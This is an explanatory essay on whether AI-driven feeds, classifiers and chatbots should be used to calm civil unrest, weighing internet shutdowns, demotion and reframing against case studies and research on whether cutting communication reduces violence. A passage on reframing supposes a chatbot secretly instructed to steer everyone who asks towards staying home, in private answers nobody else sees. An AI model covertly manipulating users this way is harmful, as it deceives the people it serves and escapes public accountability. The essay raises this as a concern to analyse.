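# Should AI systems help calm civil unrest by shaping what people see?

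## What does it mean to calm a population by changing what it sees?

Civil unrest is collective public disorder or confrontation, including riots, communal attacks (in which members of one ethnic or religious group attack another) and mass protests in which some people use violence. A peaceful protest alone is not unrest. Authorities have long responded to unrest with police, curfews and appeals for calm. Because so many people now follow events on their phones, governments and technology companies also try to influence events by changing what people see on them. They shut down networks, remove posts, make posts less visible or show people reassuring messages.

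These methods are common. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, counted at least 313 deliberate internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone research examines growing trend of deliberate internet restrictions*. That count includes shutdowns unrelated to unrest, but *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) describes shutdowns as a routine official response to political tension. The quieter methods rely on artificial intelligence because there are too many posts for staff to read. *TikTok SA cracks down on harmful content* (Malinga, 2026) reports that in South Africa alone, TikTok removed 1.13 million videos for all kinds of rule-breaking in the last three months of 2025, 99.9% of them before any user had complained.

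### Three aims under one word

Officials who ask for calm may want to prevent imminent violence, to make people less afraid and less hostile, or to end a protest. The example of Port Ansel, an invented city, shows how much these aims can differ.

On a Friday evening, a post spreads through Port Ansel falsely claiming that police have beaten a student to death in a cell. The student is in hospital with a broken arm. On Saturday, 20,000 people march on city hall. Many believe the rumour, but many others would have come anyway, because two people did die in the same police station last year and nobody has published an inquiry. Meanwhile, a dozen men plan to set fire to a block of flats where police families live, and they have posted the address and the time, eleven that night.

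To prevent the fire, somebody has to take down the post with the address, warn the families and send help. These steps can succeed completely even if the city stays furious. They may even make people more afraid, because an evacuation warning is frightening, as it should be.

Lowering fear and hostility might instead require a film of the student talking from the hospital bed, shown to everyone who saw the rumour. Some marchers would go home, but the men with petrol may not care whether the rumour is true, and the people marching over the two real deaths have no reason to stop.

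The mayor, whose job is at risk, wants the square empty. Cutting mobile data might or might not achieve that. Either way, the arsonists already know the address, the families would no longer be able to receive a warning on their phones, and nobody could look up whether the student is alive. A threat to shoot might also clear the square, but it would do so by making everybody more afraid.

A platform could receive any of these requests in the same words, "help us calm the city." Real requests do mix the aims. For example, India's October 2026 advisory to Meta, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Centre asks Meta to ensure recommendation systems do not expose users* (2026), listed "public confusion, apprehension, violence or disturbance of public order" together.

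*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, an essay that draws on professional peacebuilding, separates constructive conflict, in which opponents fight over an issue but still recognise each other's dignity, from destructive conflict, in which the opponents themselves become the enemy. Researchers often measure destructive conflict by affective polarization, meaning dislike and distrust of the people on the other side rather than disagreement with their policies. The essay recommends that platforms stop rewarding destructive conflict, but it rejects suppressing all conflict, which it calls "authoritarian pacification". On that view, it is proper to try to lower hostility in Port Ansel, but not to try to empty the square. These aims are harder to separate on the night itself, when the front rows of the march may be chanting for an inquiry while the back rows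 chant that every officer deserves to burn.

Measured hostility can also fall while support for violence stays the same. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment with 9,386 social media users, tested several ways of reordering feeds. Affective polarization fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, and support for partisan violence did not change. A platform therefore could not assume that making people like each other slightly more had made anyone safer.

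### From blackout to conversation

The available measures run from the bluntest to the mildest roughly as follows.

| Measure | Who can do it | Can users tell? | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown: cutting internet or mobile data in a place | An authority gives the order and network operators carry it out | At once | Messages, news, payments, maps, official warnings |
| Platform block: making a named service unreachable | An authority gives the order and network operators carry it out | Yes, though it can pass for a fault | One service, and the people they can reach only there |
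| Switching off a feature, such as live video or location maps | The platform, alone or at a government's request | Only if they try to use it | A way to witness events, or to steer clear of them |
| Removal of a post or account | The platform | The author, if the platform sends a notice; readers seldom | The post, including its value as evidence |
| Demotion: leaving a post up but showing it to fewer people | The platform | Hardly ever | Authors lose an audience; readers lose posts they would have seen |
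| Labels and context | The platform, sometimes with fact-checkers or users | Yes | Little, unless the label is wrong |
| Promoted messages | The platform, an authority, or anyone who buys advertising | They see the message, but not always who is behind it | Room for other posts |
| One-to-one conversation with an AI assistant | The company that runs the assistant, or an organisation that builds a service on it | They see the answer, but not the instructions behind it | Possibly, an independent source of answers |

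Shutdowns and platform blocks affect everyone in an area, including people who never posted anything. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) reports that in October 2026 authorities, citing security, cut the internet in parts of Delhi during a protest over the electoral roll. In the same month the French government reportedly asked phone operators about blocking social networks before a weekend of protest but did not cut access, according to The Rio Times' *France Weighed Cutting Social Media Access* (2026).

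Changes to a single feature can be much narrower. During protests in Albania that October, TikTok blocked searches it considered inciting and limited what people could earn from live broadcasts, the journalist Armando Meta reported in *Masat e reja të TikTok ndaj trazirave* (2026). Limiting earnings leaves every broadcast up but removes one reason to film a riot.

Platforms can also respond differently to the same speaker. During the American protests of 2020, President Trump posted that looting would lead to shooting. Twitter covered the post with a warning that users had to click past, Snapchat stopped promoting his material in its Discover tab, and Facebook left the post alone. Brookings' *Zuckerberg's dilemma* recounts the episode and reports Mark Zuckerberg's remark that prolonged unrest might call for temporary rules. Facebook later put that idea into practice as its "break the glass"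 measures.

Demoting a post slightly can drastically reduce its reach. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes a simulation of one post spreading through a network. Lowering each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, but lowering it by 20% cut its reach tenfold. People who never see a post cannot share it, and as in an epidemic, the spread dies out once each sharer brings in too few new ones. Users seldom find out that their posts were demoted, because reach varies so much anyway that a demoted post looks like an unlucky one. For the same reason, some people who complain of secret suppression have only been unlucky.

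A platform can also demote content as part of its regular design. In November 2026, Meta said it had changed which suggestive and violent posts Instagram recommends to people in India from accounts they do not follow. The change applied to what Instagram promotes and was not a blanket ban, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says It Tuned Instagram To Curb Suggestive, Violent Content in India* (2026).

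Labels, promoted messages and conversation are forms of reframing: changing how people encounter events without hiding other posts. Reframing can be entirely open, as when the fire brigade posts a notice under its own name. It becomes covert influence when someone tries to change what people believe or feel while hiding who is behind the attempt, or that it is happening at all.

An AI assistant makes that easier to do unnoticed. Suppose someone in Port Ansel asks a chatbot whether the student is dead. The assistant can say that he is alive and point to the hospital's statement. Or it can follow an instruction, hidden from the user, to steer everyone who asks towards staying at home. Nobody else sees that conversation, and the next person gets a differently worded answer, so a journalist who suspected manipulation would have no public message to use as evidence, as they would with a poster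 or advertisement.

So milder measures are not always easier to hold to account. An internet shutdown does enormous damage, but the whole city knows about it within a minute. Demoting posts may do each user almost no harm, but the public cannot object because it has no way of noticing.

### How a feed gets its order

A feed is the list of posts that a user scrolls through in an app. Most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one sitting, as Meta notes of Facebook, so software called a ranking system has to put the posts in order.

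Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes how Facebook ranks the posts in a user's feed. The system gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and pages, leaving out any that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. A fast, simple model cuts these down to about 500, and further processes reduce the spread of what Meta calls problematic content. Other models then predict how the user will react to each remaining post, for instance by commenting or scrolling past. The system turns these predictions into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score.

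X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, which makes the scoring step easier to see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release from the user's screen back to its sources. Some 1,700 posts enter, a model predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each, and the basic score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is the probability that this user will react in a certain way, such as liking or replying, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. X does not disclose the weights it uses, but in documentation from 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

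A simplified example from Port Ansel counts only likes and replies. For every 1,000 people who see the rumour, the model predicts 4 likes and 6 replies, most of them angry. For the hospital's correction, it predicts 10 likes and 1 reply. With the 2023 weights, the rumour scores 4 + 27 × 6 = 166 and the correction scores 10 + 27 × 1 = 37, so the rumour ranks first. If X counted a reply the same as a like, the rumour would score 10 and the correction 11. If X kept its weights but multiplied the rumour's score by 0.2, the rumour would score about 33. Either change would put the correction first and leave both posts online.

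AI can play three roles here. It can detect posts, order them, and write or speak.

Platforms detect posts with a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a post belongs to some category, such as incitement (speech that urges others to violence or other unlawful acts and is likely to bring them about). The platform chooses the probability above which it acts. With a low threshold in Port Ansel, it catches the post with the address and probably also a neighbour's plea not to burn the flats, because the two share most of their words. Raising the threshold spares the plea but may miss the address. Platforms then use the results in their other methods. Meta, for example, removes posts that its systems predict to be objectionable, or ranks them lower.

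The scoring just described does the ordering. Language models do the writing and speaking, and can draft a label, write a reassuring message or answer a worried resident.

One model can do several of these jobs. In the 2025 code, X's language model, Grok, labels posts, and four filters can drop those it labels as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Bekavac and Mayer found that the release gives only the names of these labels. The criteria are inside the model, so an outsider cannot tell whether film of an officer beating a marcher would count as violent. In the code X released in January 2026, a model with an architecture taken from Grok also predicts engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

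No feed is neutral, because every feed ranks posts by some rule. A company that changes nothing during a riot is still choosing to keep the rule it wrote for ordinary days. Showing the newest posts first favours whoever posts most often, and in Port Ansel it would put the latest repetition of the rumour above a correction from an hour ago. Ranking by engagement has a different bias. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 AI-driven accounts on X just after the 2024 US election and found more toxic and polarizing posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A platform could instead rank by what users say they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that this reduces angry and hostile posts but may show people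 more from their own side. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, writes that designers build feeds around goals, and that these goals involve hard trade-offs.

That argument has limits. A rule that a company publishes in advance and applies to everyone differs from one it switches on for one city, on one night, after a call from the mayor. Users can check the order of a newest-first feed by looking at the timestamps, but they have no similar way to check whether a post has been demoted.

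### Does it work, and who has the right to ask?

Whether a measure works depends on the aim. A blackout that empties the square in Port Ansel achieves the mayor's aim but not that of the families in the flats. There is some evidence that reordering posts can change minds. *Algorithms Shift Polarization* (Becker, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reranked people's X feeds and shifted their political attitudes by as much as American surveys record over several years. It is harder to test whether reordering posts can change what a crowd does on a Saturday night, because nobody can run the same night again without the measure.

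Whether someone has the right to request a measure is a separate question from whether the measure works. A state request is any attempt by a public authority to get a company to change what users see, from a binding court order to an informal suggestion. It may come from a fire brigade, a mayor facing calls to resign, or the police. In Port Ansel, the police probably know the most about the planned arson, and they also have the most to gain if people stop talking about the two deaths in their cells.

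## What happened when governments blocked networks during unrest?

Access Now, which counted the 313 shutdowns of 2025, also sorts them by trigger, meaning the event during which an authority acted. Rosson and Anthonio, in *Rising repression meets global resistance*, the organisation's annual report, give these figures:

| Trigger | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
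| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| Exams, to prevent cheating | 11 | 6 |

Six shutdowns appear in two rows because they happened during protests over an election. At least a hundred others had different triggers, such as religious holidays.

The total includes platform blocks as well as full shutdowns, so Kenya's blocking of a messaging app during school exams counts as much as a national blackout. The total is also too low. It includes 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities, but Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* mentions emerging evidence of hundreds or even thousands of disruptions there.

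Indian law requires officials to publish their shutdown orders. Elsewhere, authorities publicly admitted to only a third of the protest shutdowns, so people are often not told who cut their connection or when it will return. Authorities who gave a reason usually cited national security or public safety. Most of these shutdowns came during protests against the government or by opposition parties.

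Network restrictions do not always end when the unrest does. After protests in Togo in June 2025, in which seven people reportedly died, the authorities slowed the internet from nine in the morning until midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September. They also blocked Facebook, Signal, YouTube and other services, some for three months. Worldwide, 75 shutdowns from 2025 continued into 2026.

The five cases below range from a week without Facebook to a national blackout, and the last is a block that never happened.

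### Sri Lanka, 2018 and 2019

In late February 2018, four Muslim men beat a truck driver from Sri Lanka's Sinhalese majority after a traffic dispute in the Kandy district. He died in early March, and Sinhalese mobs began attacking Muslim homes, shops and mosques. The government declared a state of emergency on 6 March. The next day it blocked Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Viber. Officials said rioters were using them to spread hatred and organise attacks. The government restored the last of the services on 15 March.

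The attacks died down within days. But Kandy was also under curfew, with soldiers on the streets, so it is hard to tell what the block added.

Many people also bypassed the block with a virtual private network, or VPN. The app encrypts a phone's traffic and sends it to a computer in another country, which then fetches the blocked site. The phone company sees only a connection to that computer. Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, a Sri Lankan researcher who tracked Facebook activity during the block, found that much of the posting continued.

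A block that people can evade does not affect everyone equally. Someone organising an arson attack has every reason to spend ten minutes installing a VPN, but a grandmother who relies on WhatsApp to find out whether the road home is safe may never have heard of one. Still, the block may have slowed the casual sharing of rumours, which could matter a lot if a riot grows by drawing in bystanders.

Sri Lankan officials, who had been complaining to Facebook about hate speech, told The New York Times that the company's representatives contacted them only after the country blocked the platform.

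On Easter Sunday, 21 April 2019, Islamist suicide bombers killed more than 250 people in Sri Lankan churches and hotels. Within hours the government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram, YouTube and several other services, saying that false reports were spreading. By then VPNs were so familiar that the authorities also blocked at least one popular VPN service. No large riot broke out before they lifted the restrictions on 30 April.

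About two weeks later, on 12 May, a quarrel over a Facebook post led to attacks on Muslims in the town of Chilaw, and the government blocked social media again. On 13 May, with the new block in force, mobs attacked Muslim homes, shops and mosques in several towns and killed a man. Taken alone, the events of April would suggest that blocking social media works, and those of May would suggest the opposite.

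### New Caledonia, 2024

New Caledonia is a French territory in the South Pacific. In May 2024 the French parliament was preparing to let more of the territory's recent settlers vote in local elections, and many indigenous Kanak people feared this would end their hopes of independence. Riots broke out around the capital, Nouméa, on 13 May. France declared a state of emergency, and on 15 May the prime minister, Gabriel Attal, ordered TikTok blocked throughout the territory. The block lasted two weeks.

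Attal's office gave the press an unusual reason for the block, which the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2024) quoted in a court filing against the order. The office blamed foreign interference and manipulation on a platform with a Chinese parent company, and disinformation fed by foreign countries. That explanation is mostly about who was behind the posts, and much less about whether rioters were using TikTok to find each other, which is what a block would need to disrupt. Even in court, the group could only infer the legal basis for the order, apparently the state-of-emergency law of 1955.

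Rioting and deaths continued while TikTok was blocked. Unrest flared up again over the following months, and 14 people died in all. During the same two weeks as the block, the authorities also imposed a curfew and sent large police reinforcements, and President Macron visited and promised not to force the voting reform through. Any of these could have done more to calm the unrest than blocking TikTok, and Macron's promise addressed what people were angry about.

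France's highest administrative court later ruled against the block. By then the government had shown that such a block was possible, and French politicians returned to the idea in 2026.

### Nepal, 2025

In Nepal the ban came before the unrest. On 4 September 2025 the government told operators to block 26 services, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, because the companies had missed a deadline to register. It said registration was a way to deal with fake accounts, hate speech and online crime. TikTok had registered, so it stayed available.

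Young Nepalis had spent the previous weeks sharing posts about corruption and about the luxuries that politicians' children showed off online. Many saw the ban as an attempt to silence them. The ban also cut off the apps that families used to talk to relatives working abroad, so it annoyed people who had never posted about politics.

On 8 September thousands marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted its social media ban that night, but by then the protesters were also angry about the deaths. The next day crowds burned parliament, government offices and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

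Corruption and a lack of jobs had been making people angry for years, and were probably deeper causes than the ban. But the ban gave people with many different complaints the same complaint in the same week, and lifting it four days later did not undo that.

Rosson and Anthonio record two shutdowns in Nepal in 2025 but do not include Nepal in their list of countries with protest shutdowns. This is presumably because they sort shutdowns by trigger, which leaves no obvious category for a ban that comes before the unrest and helps to bring down a government.

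### Iran, 2026

Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in Tehran on 28 December 2025, spread across the country and turned against the government. On 8 January 2026 the authorities cut almost all internet access and much of the phone network. They began to restore partial access in late January. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said the government had cut the internet only after it faced terrorist operations directed from abroad.

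The violence got far worse. Security forces did most of the killing on 8 and 9 January, just as the government blocked the country's networks. By 12 February, according to Rosson and Anthonio, investigators had confirmed 7,002 killings and were still looking into more than 11,730 other cases. The government's figure was about 3,100.

Rosson and Anthonio call the blackout a clear effort to hide grave abuses. The timing is consistent with that, but the authorities may also have wanted to stop protesters from telling each other where to gather. The blackout left families and investigators still trying, weeks later, to establish who had died.

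A few months earlier, the Tanzanian authorities had also imposed a five-day national blackout around the election of 29 October 2025, while police shot at protesters. Maria Sarungi, a Tanzanian activist whom Access Now quotes, puts the number of people killed in the thousands. Residents filmed what they saw, and activists got the recordings out in small batches. The recordings became evidence once the connection returned. A blackout can therefore delay proof without destroying it, but the delay may be all a government needs while the shooting is going on.

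Access Now found that 70 shutdowns in 2025 coincided with murder, torture, rape, apparent war crimes or other grave abuses. It counted only abuses that happened in the same area and period as a verified shutdown. This overlap does not show that the shutdowns helped anyone commit the abuses.

The damage to emergency information is easier to establish. The authorities in the Democratic Republic of Congo cut the internet on 23 January 2025 as M23 rebels advanced on the city of Goma. A UN humanitarian official reported that without full access, the relief effort "remains severely hindered". An aid worker in Tamu, a township in Myanmar, said people watched their phones and ran to underground shelters when the signal dropped, because they had learned that a cut meant an air strike was coming. Both places were at war, which is different from a riot, but people caught in a riot also need to know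 which streets are burning and whether an ambulance can get through.

Satellite internet offers one way round a national blackout, but governments are targeting it more often. Access Now recorded 14 shutdowns aimed at satellite services in 2025, up from four the year before, and Iran was among the seven countries affected.

### France, 2026

On Saturday 17 October 2026, people across France protested over the cost of living and the poor state of schools. In several cities rioters looted shops, started fires and fought the police. The interior ministry counted nearly 2,400 arrests and nearly 1,000 injured officers by the end of the weekend, according to *Ex-French PM Attal wants to block social media in riots* (2026). On Monday, Attal, a former prime minister now running for president, argued that the state should be able to block platforms temporarily in areas where riots were taking place.

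Two days before another big day of protest was due on 24 October, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu asked France's four main operators to be ready to cut access to TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and X in case urban violence broke out again. The investigative outlet Blast (2026) revealed his letter. He called the measure "exploratory". His reason, according to *France prepared a TikTok and Instagram block for protests* (2026), was that looters and roaming groups had coordinated on social networks the previous weekend.

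The plan was to block the apps for a few hours, mainly on mobile networks, by filtering the domain name system (DNS), which works like a directory. When somebody opens TikTok, the phone first looks up the numerical address of TikTok's servers, usually in a directory that the mobile operator runs. If the operator makes the directory return nothing, the app fails to load. This method is cheap, but users can get round it by switching to another directory or using a VPN. They could also have joined a Wi-Fi network, since the plan largely excluded home broadband.

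Lecornu's staff then met the operators' legal directors online. Anadolu Agency's *France reportedly asked telecom operators to prepare for social media restrictions* (2026) reports that, according to the minutes, the government wanted to limit the block to mobile phones in specific areas. The operators had reservations and said they could not do it at such short notice. *Le Premier ministre Sébastien Lecornu envisageait de couper l'accès à TikTok* describes their doubts as both legal and technical. Part of the difficulty is that one directory server usually handles requests from phones across a wide area, so an operator cannot easily use it to limit a block to a few streets. A block had been much easier in New Caledonia because there was only one mobile operator and the block covered the whole territory.

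On 24 October hundreds of thousands of people marched, and the government blocked nothing. Users noticed faults on social networks that weekend, and RTL's *Manifestations du 24 octobre* (2026) discussed whether the government had restricted access. Once people know that a government has prepared a block, they start to mistake ordinary faults for one.

Judging by arrests, the day was calmer than the previous Saturday. Police detained about 1,000 people, according to Anadolu Agency, fewer than half the total for the weekend of 17 October. Arrest figures are only a rough guide to unrest because they also depend on police tactics.

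Within days, the government moved from a plan for one weekend to a proposal for a standing power. Its amendment would widen the powers of Pharos, the interior ministry's service for reporting illegal content. Bazoge (2026) explains in *Mobilisations* that the amendment would allow a block on a social network that failed to remove calls to insurrection within an hour.

Lecornu's office also pressed the platforms. On 22 October, the day of the letter to the operators, it asked TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram about measures such as ending live video and location features (Rees, 2026, *Plus de live ni de géolocalisation*). In early November it reconvened a contact group of platforms, operators and officials for the first time since 2022, because it wanted posts calling for violence taken down before further demonstrations (Rees, 2026, *Réseaux sociaux*).

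According to La Lettre's *Coupure des réseaux sociaux* (2026), the platforms' lobbyists wrote to the head of Arcom, the French media regulator, to object. They cited civil liberties and the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

### Would it have happened anyway?

If the French operators had been ready and Lecornu had ordered the block on the morning of 24 October, arrests might have fallen by exactly as much as they did. Officials would then have had what looked like strong evidence that blocking TikTok stops riots, and critics would have struggled to answer it.

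Fear of the block probably doesn't explain the calm either, because Blast published the letter only that evening, although Attal had been publicly calling for blocks since the Monday. Several other things had changed since the first weekend. Lecornu had asked for local curfews, and some cities had banned demonstrations, though tens of thousands of people defied the ban in Bordeaux. Some of the rioters may also have grown tired of rioting.

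Timing makes this problem worse. Governments tend to block networks when a riot is at its height, and by then it will usually shrink soon whatever anyone does. Suppose Port Ansel has 10 arson attacks on Friday and 40 on Saturday. The mayor cuts mobile data early on Sunday, and Sunday has 15. The mayor will claim to have prevented 25 attacks, which assumes that Sunday would otherwise have had 40 again. Nobody can observe how many there would have been with the phones working. If there would have been 30, the cut halved the number of attacks. If there would have been 12, the cut made things worse, perhaps because people could no longer warn each other or because those who had been following events at home went out to see for themselves.

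The same doubt applies to the cases that seem to count against blocking. Iran's rulers may have cut the internet and sent in armed men as two parts of one decision to crush the protests. If people had still been able to share video, the rulers might have killed just as many, or they might have held back. The evidence for cause and effect is stronger in Nepal, where protesters gave the ban as a reason for marching. But anger over corruption might have brought large crowds out a month later even without the ban.

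Shutdowns cause some harm whatever the rioters would have done. For example, a person with no connection cannot look up an evacuation route. A government that orders a shutdown therefore accepts definite harm in exchange for a benefit it can only guess at. That may still be justified if a massacre seems likely within the hour, but it is much harder to defend when the shutdown lasts for weeks.

These cases are also famous because something dramatic happened. India alone had 65 shutdowns in 2025, but when a local official cuts mobile data for two days and the town stays quiet, hardly anyone elsewhere hears about it. Including those lesser-known cases might make blocks look more effective, or it might show that the towns would have stayed quiet anyway. To find out, researchers have compared many places and days with and without a shutdown.

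## Does cutting off communication reduce violence?

Suppose officials shut down the internet only in districts where they expect trouble. Each of these districts would have 8 violent incidents in a week without a shutdown, but has 6 with one. Quiet districts, which have no shutdown, have 4. The shutdowns have prevented a quarter of the violence, but a researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that shutdowns raise violence by half.

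The districts with shutdowns already differed from the others before the shutdowns began, which statisticians call selection bias. It is a real problem in India, which supplies much of the data. In the Global Information and Technology Controls Hub's *A Bayesian Analysis of Collective Action and Internet Shutdowns in India* (2022), Michael Collyer and Joss Wright analysed daily records from 2016 to 2019 and found that more riots on a given day made a shutdown that day more likely.

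Politics also affects where shutdowns happen. *The Worrying Trend of Internet Shutdowns in India* (Miner, 2023) found in data from 2016 to 2021 that Indian states ordered shutdowns most often after violence by groups linked to the opposition, especially in districts where ruling parties had less support. Shutdowns were also more common just before military offensives. Researchers who correct for recent riots still can't correct for an offensive that the army is keeping secret.

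Comparing one district before and after a shutdown can make the shutdown look more effective than it was, as in the example of Port Ansel's arson attacks. The best evidence therefore comes from places that lost their connection for reasons unrelated to how much violence was coming.

### Protests and riots in India

Jan Rydzak, then at Stanford University, matched thousands of protests in India in 2016 with the dates and places of internet shutdowns. He writes in ThePrint's *From Sri Lanka to Kashmir, shutting down social media actually fuels more violence* that each successive day of protest during a blackout brought more violence than was typical when the internet stayed on. He found no consistent effect on peaceful demonstrations.

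Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, suggests that people switch tactics when they cannot communicate. Organisers use phones to arrange a peaceful march's route, starting time and stewards, while throwing stones at a bus takes much less planning. That is plausible, but selection could produce the same pattern. If officials save shutdowns for protests that are turning violent, those protests will tend to get worse each day with or without a shutdown.

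Collyer and Wright found an apparently opposite pattern across India, where the number of riots fell slightly, by 0.08, with each further day of a shutdown. But they compared the days of a shutdown with one another, so they may only have measured how quickly riots subside.

Belenkov and Sedashov (2025), in *A cork or a faucet*, used finer data, from Indian districts between 2016 and 2022, and found more protests on the day after a shutdown. Measuring protests the next day makes it less likely that they caused the shutdown, but does not rule this out, because an official may cut the internet on Monday if a union has announced a march for Tuesday.

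Belenkov and Sedashov also had no attendance figures, and they warn that a shutdown might produce more protests but fewer protesters. If Port Ansel's march of 20,000 broke up into eight gatherings of 1,000, there would be eight times as many protests but 60% fewer protesters.

### Cairo, 28 January 2011

Something like that may have happened in Egypt. After three days of protest against President Hosni Mubarak, his government cut the internet and mobile phone networks early on 28 January 2011. Until then, the Cairo protests had stayed in and around Tahrir Square. That day they spread across the city. By six in the evening they had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the cut helped spread the protests. In the first version of this research, reviewed by Slee (2011), Hassanpour counted eight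 separate protests where there had been one.

Hassanpour's explanation uses a threshold model, in which each person joins a protest once a large enough share of their contacts has joined. For example, a woman might join once a fifth of the people she hears from are protesting. Online she hears from 20 people, and only one (5%) is protesting, so she stays at home. When the network fails, she hears only from the four who are her neighbours, including the protester. The share is now 25%, so she goes. Her opinion of the government is unchanged, but she no longer hears from the 16 people whose inactivity kept her at home.

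The model can also give the opposite result. If the protester is one of the 16 people she can no longer hear from, the blackout makes her less likely to go. The effect depends on who knows whom, which an official ordering a shutdown has no way of knowing.

Hassanpour also thinks the blackout angered people who had taken no interest in politics, and sent people out to talk face to face. Slee took the argument seriously but found it unconvincing, because the same events can be explained in other ways. For example, 28 January was a Friday, and activists had already called for large marches after midday prayers at mosques all over Cairo, so the protests might have spread across the city that afternoon even if phones had been working. Gerbaudo, in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, calls 28 January the tipping point of the revolution, which also makes it an unusual day to generalise from.

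### A signal from the next district

Indian officials who order an internet shutdown cannot fully control who loses access. They order shutdowns by district, but radio signals cross district borders. Most Indian phone masts reach less than five kilometres, though a few rural ones reach as far as 70. People near a border can therefore stay online through a mast in the next district.

In the preliminary paper *Disconnecting Dissent*, Schiller (2024) used this accident to avoid selection bias. He compared subdistricts where neighbouring masts still covered at least half the area with adjoining subdistricts that had lost their signal. Officials had wanted to cut off both groups at the same time and for the same reason. He excluded Jammu and Kashmir, where shutdowns were too long and complicated to compare with others, which left 102 subdistricts that kept a signal and 128 that lost it.

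In the week after a shutdown began, riots fell by about 0.46 per subdistrict where people still had a signal, but by only about 0.21 where they had lost it, compared with the week before. Losing the internet therefore left each subdistrict with about 0.25 more riots than it would otherwise have had. An official who looked only at the cut-off areas would see riots falling and wrongly credit the shutdown. Schiller found no detectable effect on protests.

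Schiller also tested Hassanpour's idea. More subdistricts had riots after losing the internet, but protests did not spread in the same way. Most of the effect came from places that already had unrest. He suspects that people with the same grievances still turned out, but in less organised crowds that were more likely to become violent.

This is the most convincing evidence that shutdowns can backfire, but it is not very precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.47 extra riots, and one of Schiller's stricter calculations widens it enough to include zero. His method also works mainly at the rural edges of districts, because the long-range masts are there, so the effect might be different in cities.

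### Fewer demonstrations, as many attacks

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. Six weeks later it ordered phone companies to stop all mobile data across the country, so there was no exempt area to use as a comparison. But the order changed little in townships where hardly anyone had a usable signal. Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control* therefore mapped signal strength and compared well-connected townships with poorly connected ones.

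Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half, and demonstrations fell by about 25%. The shutdown reduced protests by a further 8 to 9% for every additional 10,000 connected people in a township. There was no matching fall in armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Fertig concludes that shutdowns mainly suppress peaceful protest rather than violence.

One weakness of the comparison is that well-connected townships tend to be urban, and the army was shooting demonstrators in the cities during the same weeks. Some people may have stayed home because they feared being shot, not because they had missed the announcement of a march. Fertig's figures on Facebook use show that the cut reached people, but not how much of the fall in protests came from fear.

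In later shutdowns, Facebook activity still dropped, but Fertig could no longer detect an effect on demonstrations. By then the army was arresting people for political posts and its supporters were posting many threats on Facebook, so many opponents had probably stopped organising there and lost little when it was blocked. Over the longer run, townships with better internet access had more political violence and more military control, according to *Technology of Liberation or Control*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which supported the research.

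### When the internet fails by accident

The best case for cutting communication comes from Germany, although officials there did not cut it. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019 working paper; revised version published in a journal in 2021) studied 3,335 incidents directed at refugees between January 2015 and early 2017, including arson, assaults and damage to refugees' homes.

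Müller and Schwarz measured online hostility by counting posts containing the word "refugee" on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. They also estimated how many people in each municipality used the page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in municipalities with more users of the AfD page. The results were similar when they instead measured Facebook use by the number of people active on Nutella's page, which suggests that local support for the far right does not by itself explain the pattern.

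They then looked at what happened during eight major Facebook outages and 313 cases in which a municipality had severe internet problems in a given week. These failures had technical causes, so nobody had chosen the places because of expected violence. The link between posts and attacks disappeared during the failures. During the local internet outages, attacks on refugees were about 70% below average.

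The 70% figure is large, but it depends on very few attacks that did not happen. The 3,335 incidents were spread over almost 500,000 municipality-weeks, so an average set of 313 municipality-weeks would contain about two. To test whether the result was due to chance, Müller and Schwarz generated 500 random sets of outages, and 97% of these gave a weaker result than the real ones. Attacks also fell in the weeks of national Facebook outages, mostly where the AfD had many users, which provides separate support. But Facebook outages usually last hours, so it would be surprising if they prevented attacks for a whole week.

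Still, Müller and Schwarz largely avoid the selection problem, and their mechanism makes sense. They think Facebook pushes some people who already hate refugees into acting, rather than creating that hatred from nothing. Big news stories such as Brexit also weakened the link in weeks when they competed for people's attention.

A study from India is often taken to show the same thing. *Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025) compares daily hashtags with 99 attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten northern and central states between September 2020 and February 2022. The hashtags come from 22.4 million posts on Koo, a social network popular with Hindu nationalists that has since closed.

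Some hashtags on Koo used the phrase "Jai Shri Ram", or "Glory to Lord Ram", an expression of devotion that Hindu nationalists have also used as a battle cry. When these hashtags made up a larger share of activity on the platform, more attacks followed the next day. Fewer attacks followed hashtags that invoked Kabir, a 15th-century saint whose ideas drew on both Hinduism and Islam. Hashtags about cricket did not predict attacks. When internet outages affected many districts in a state, the Ram and Kabir hashtags no longer predicted attacks there.

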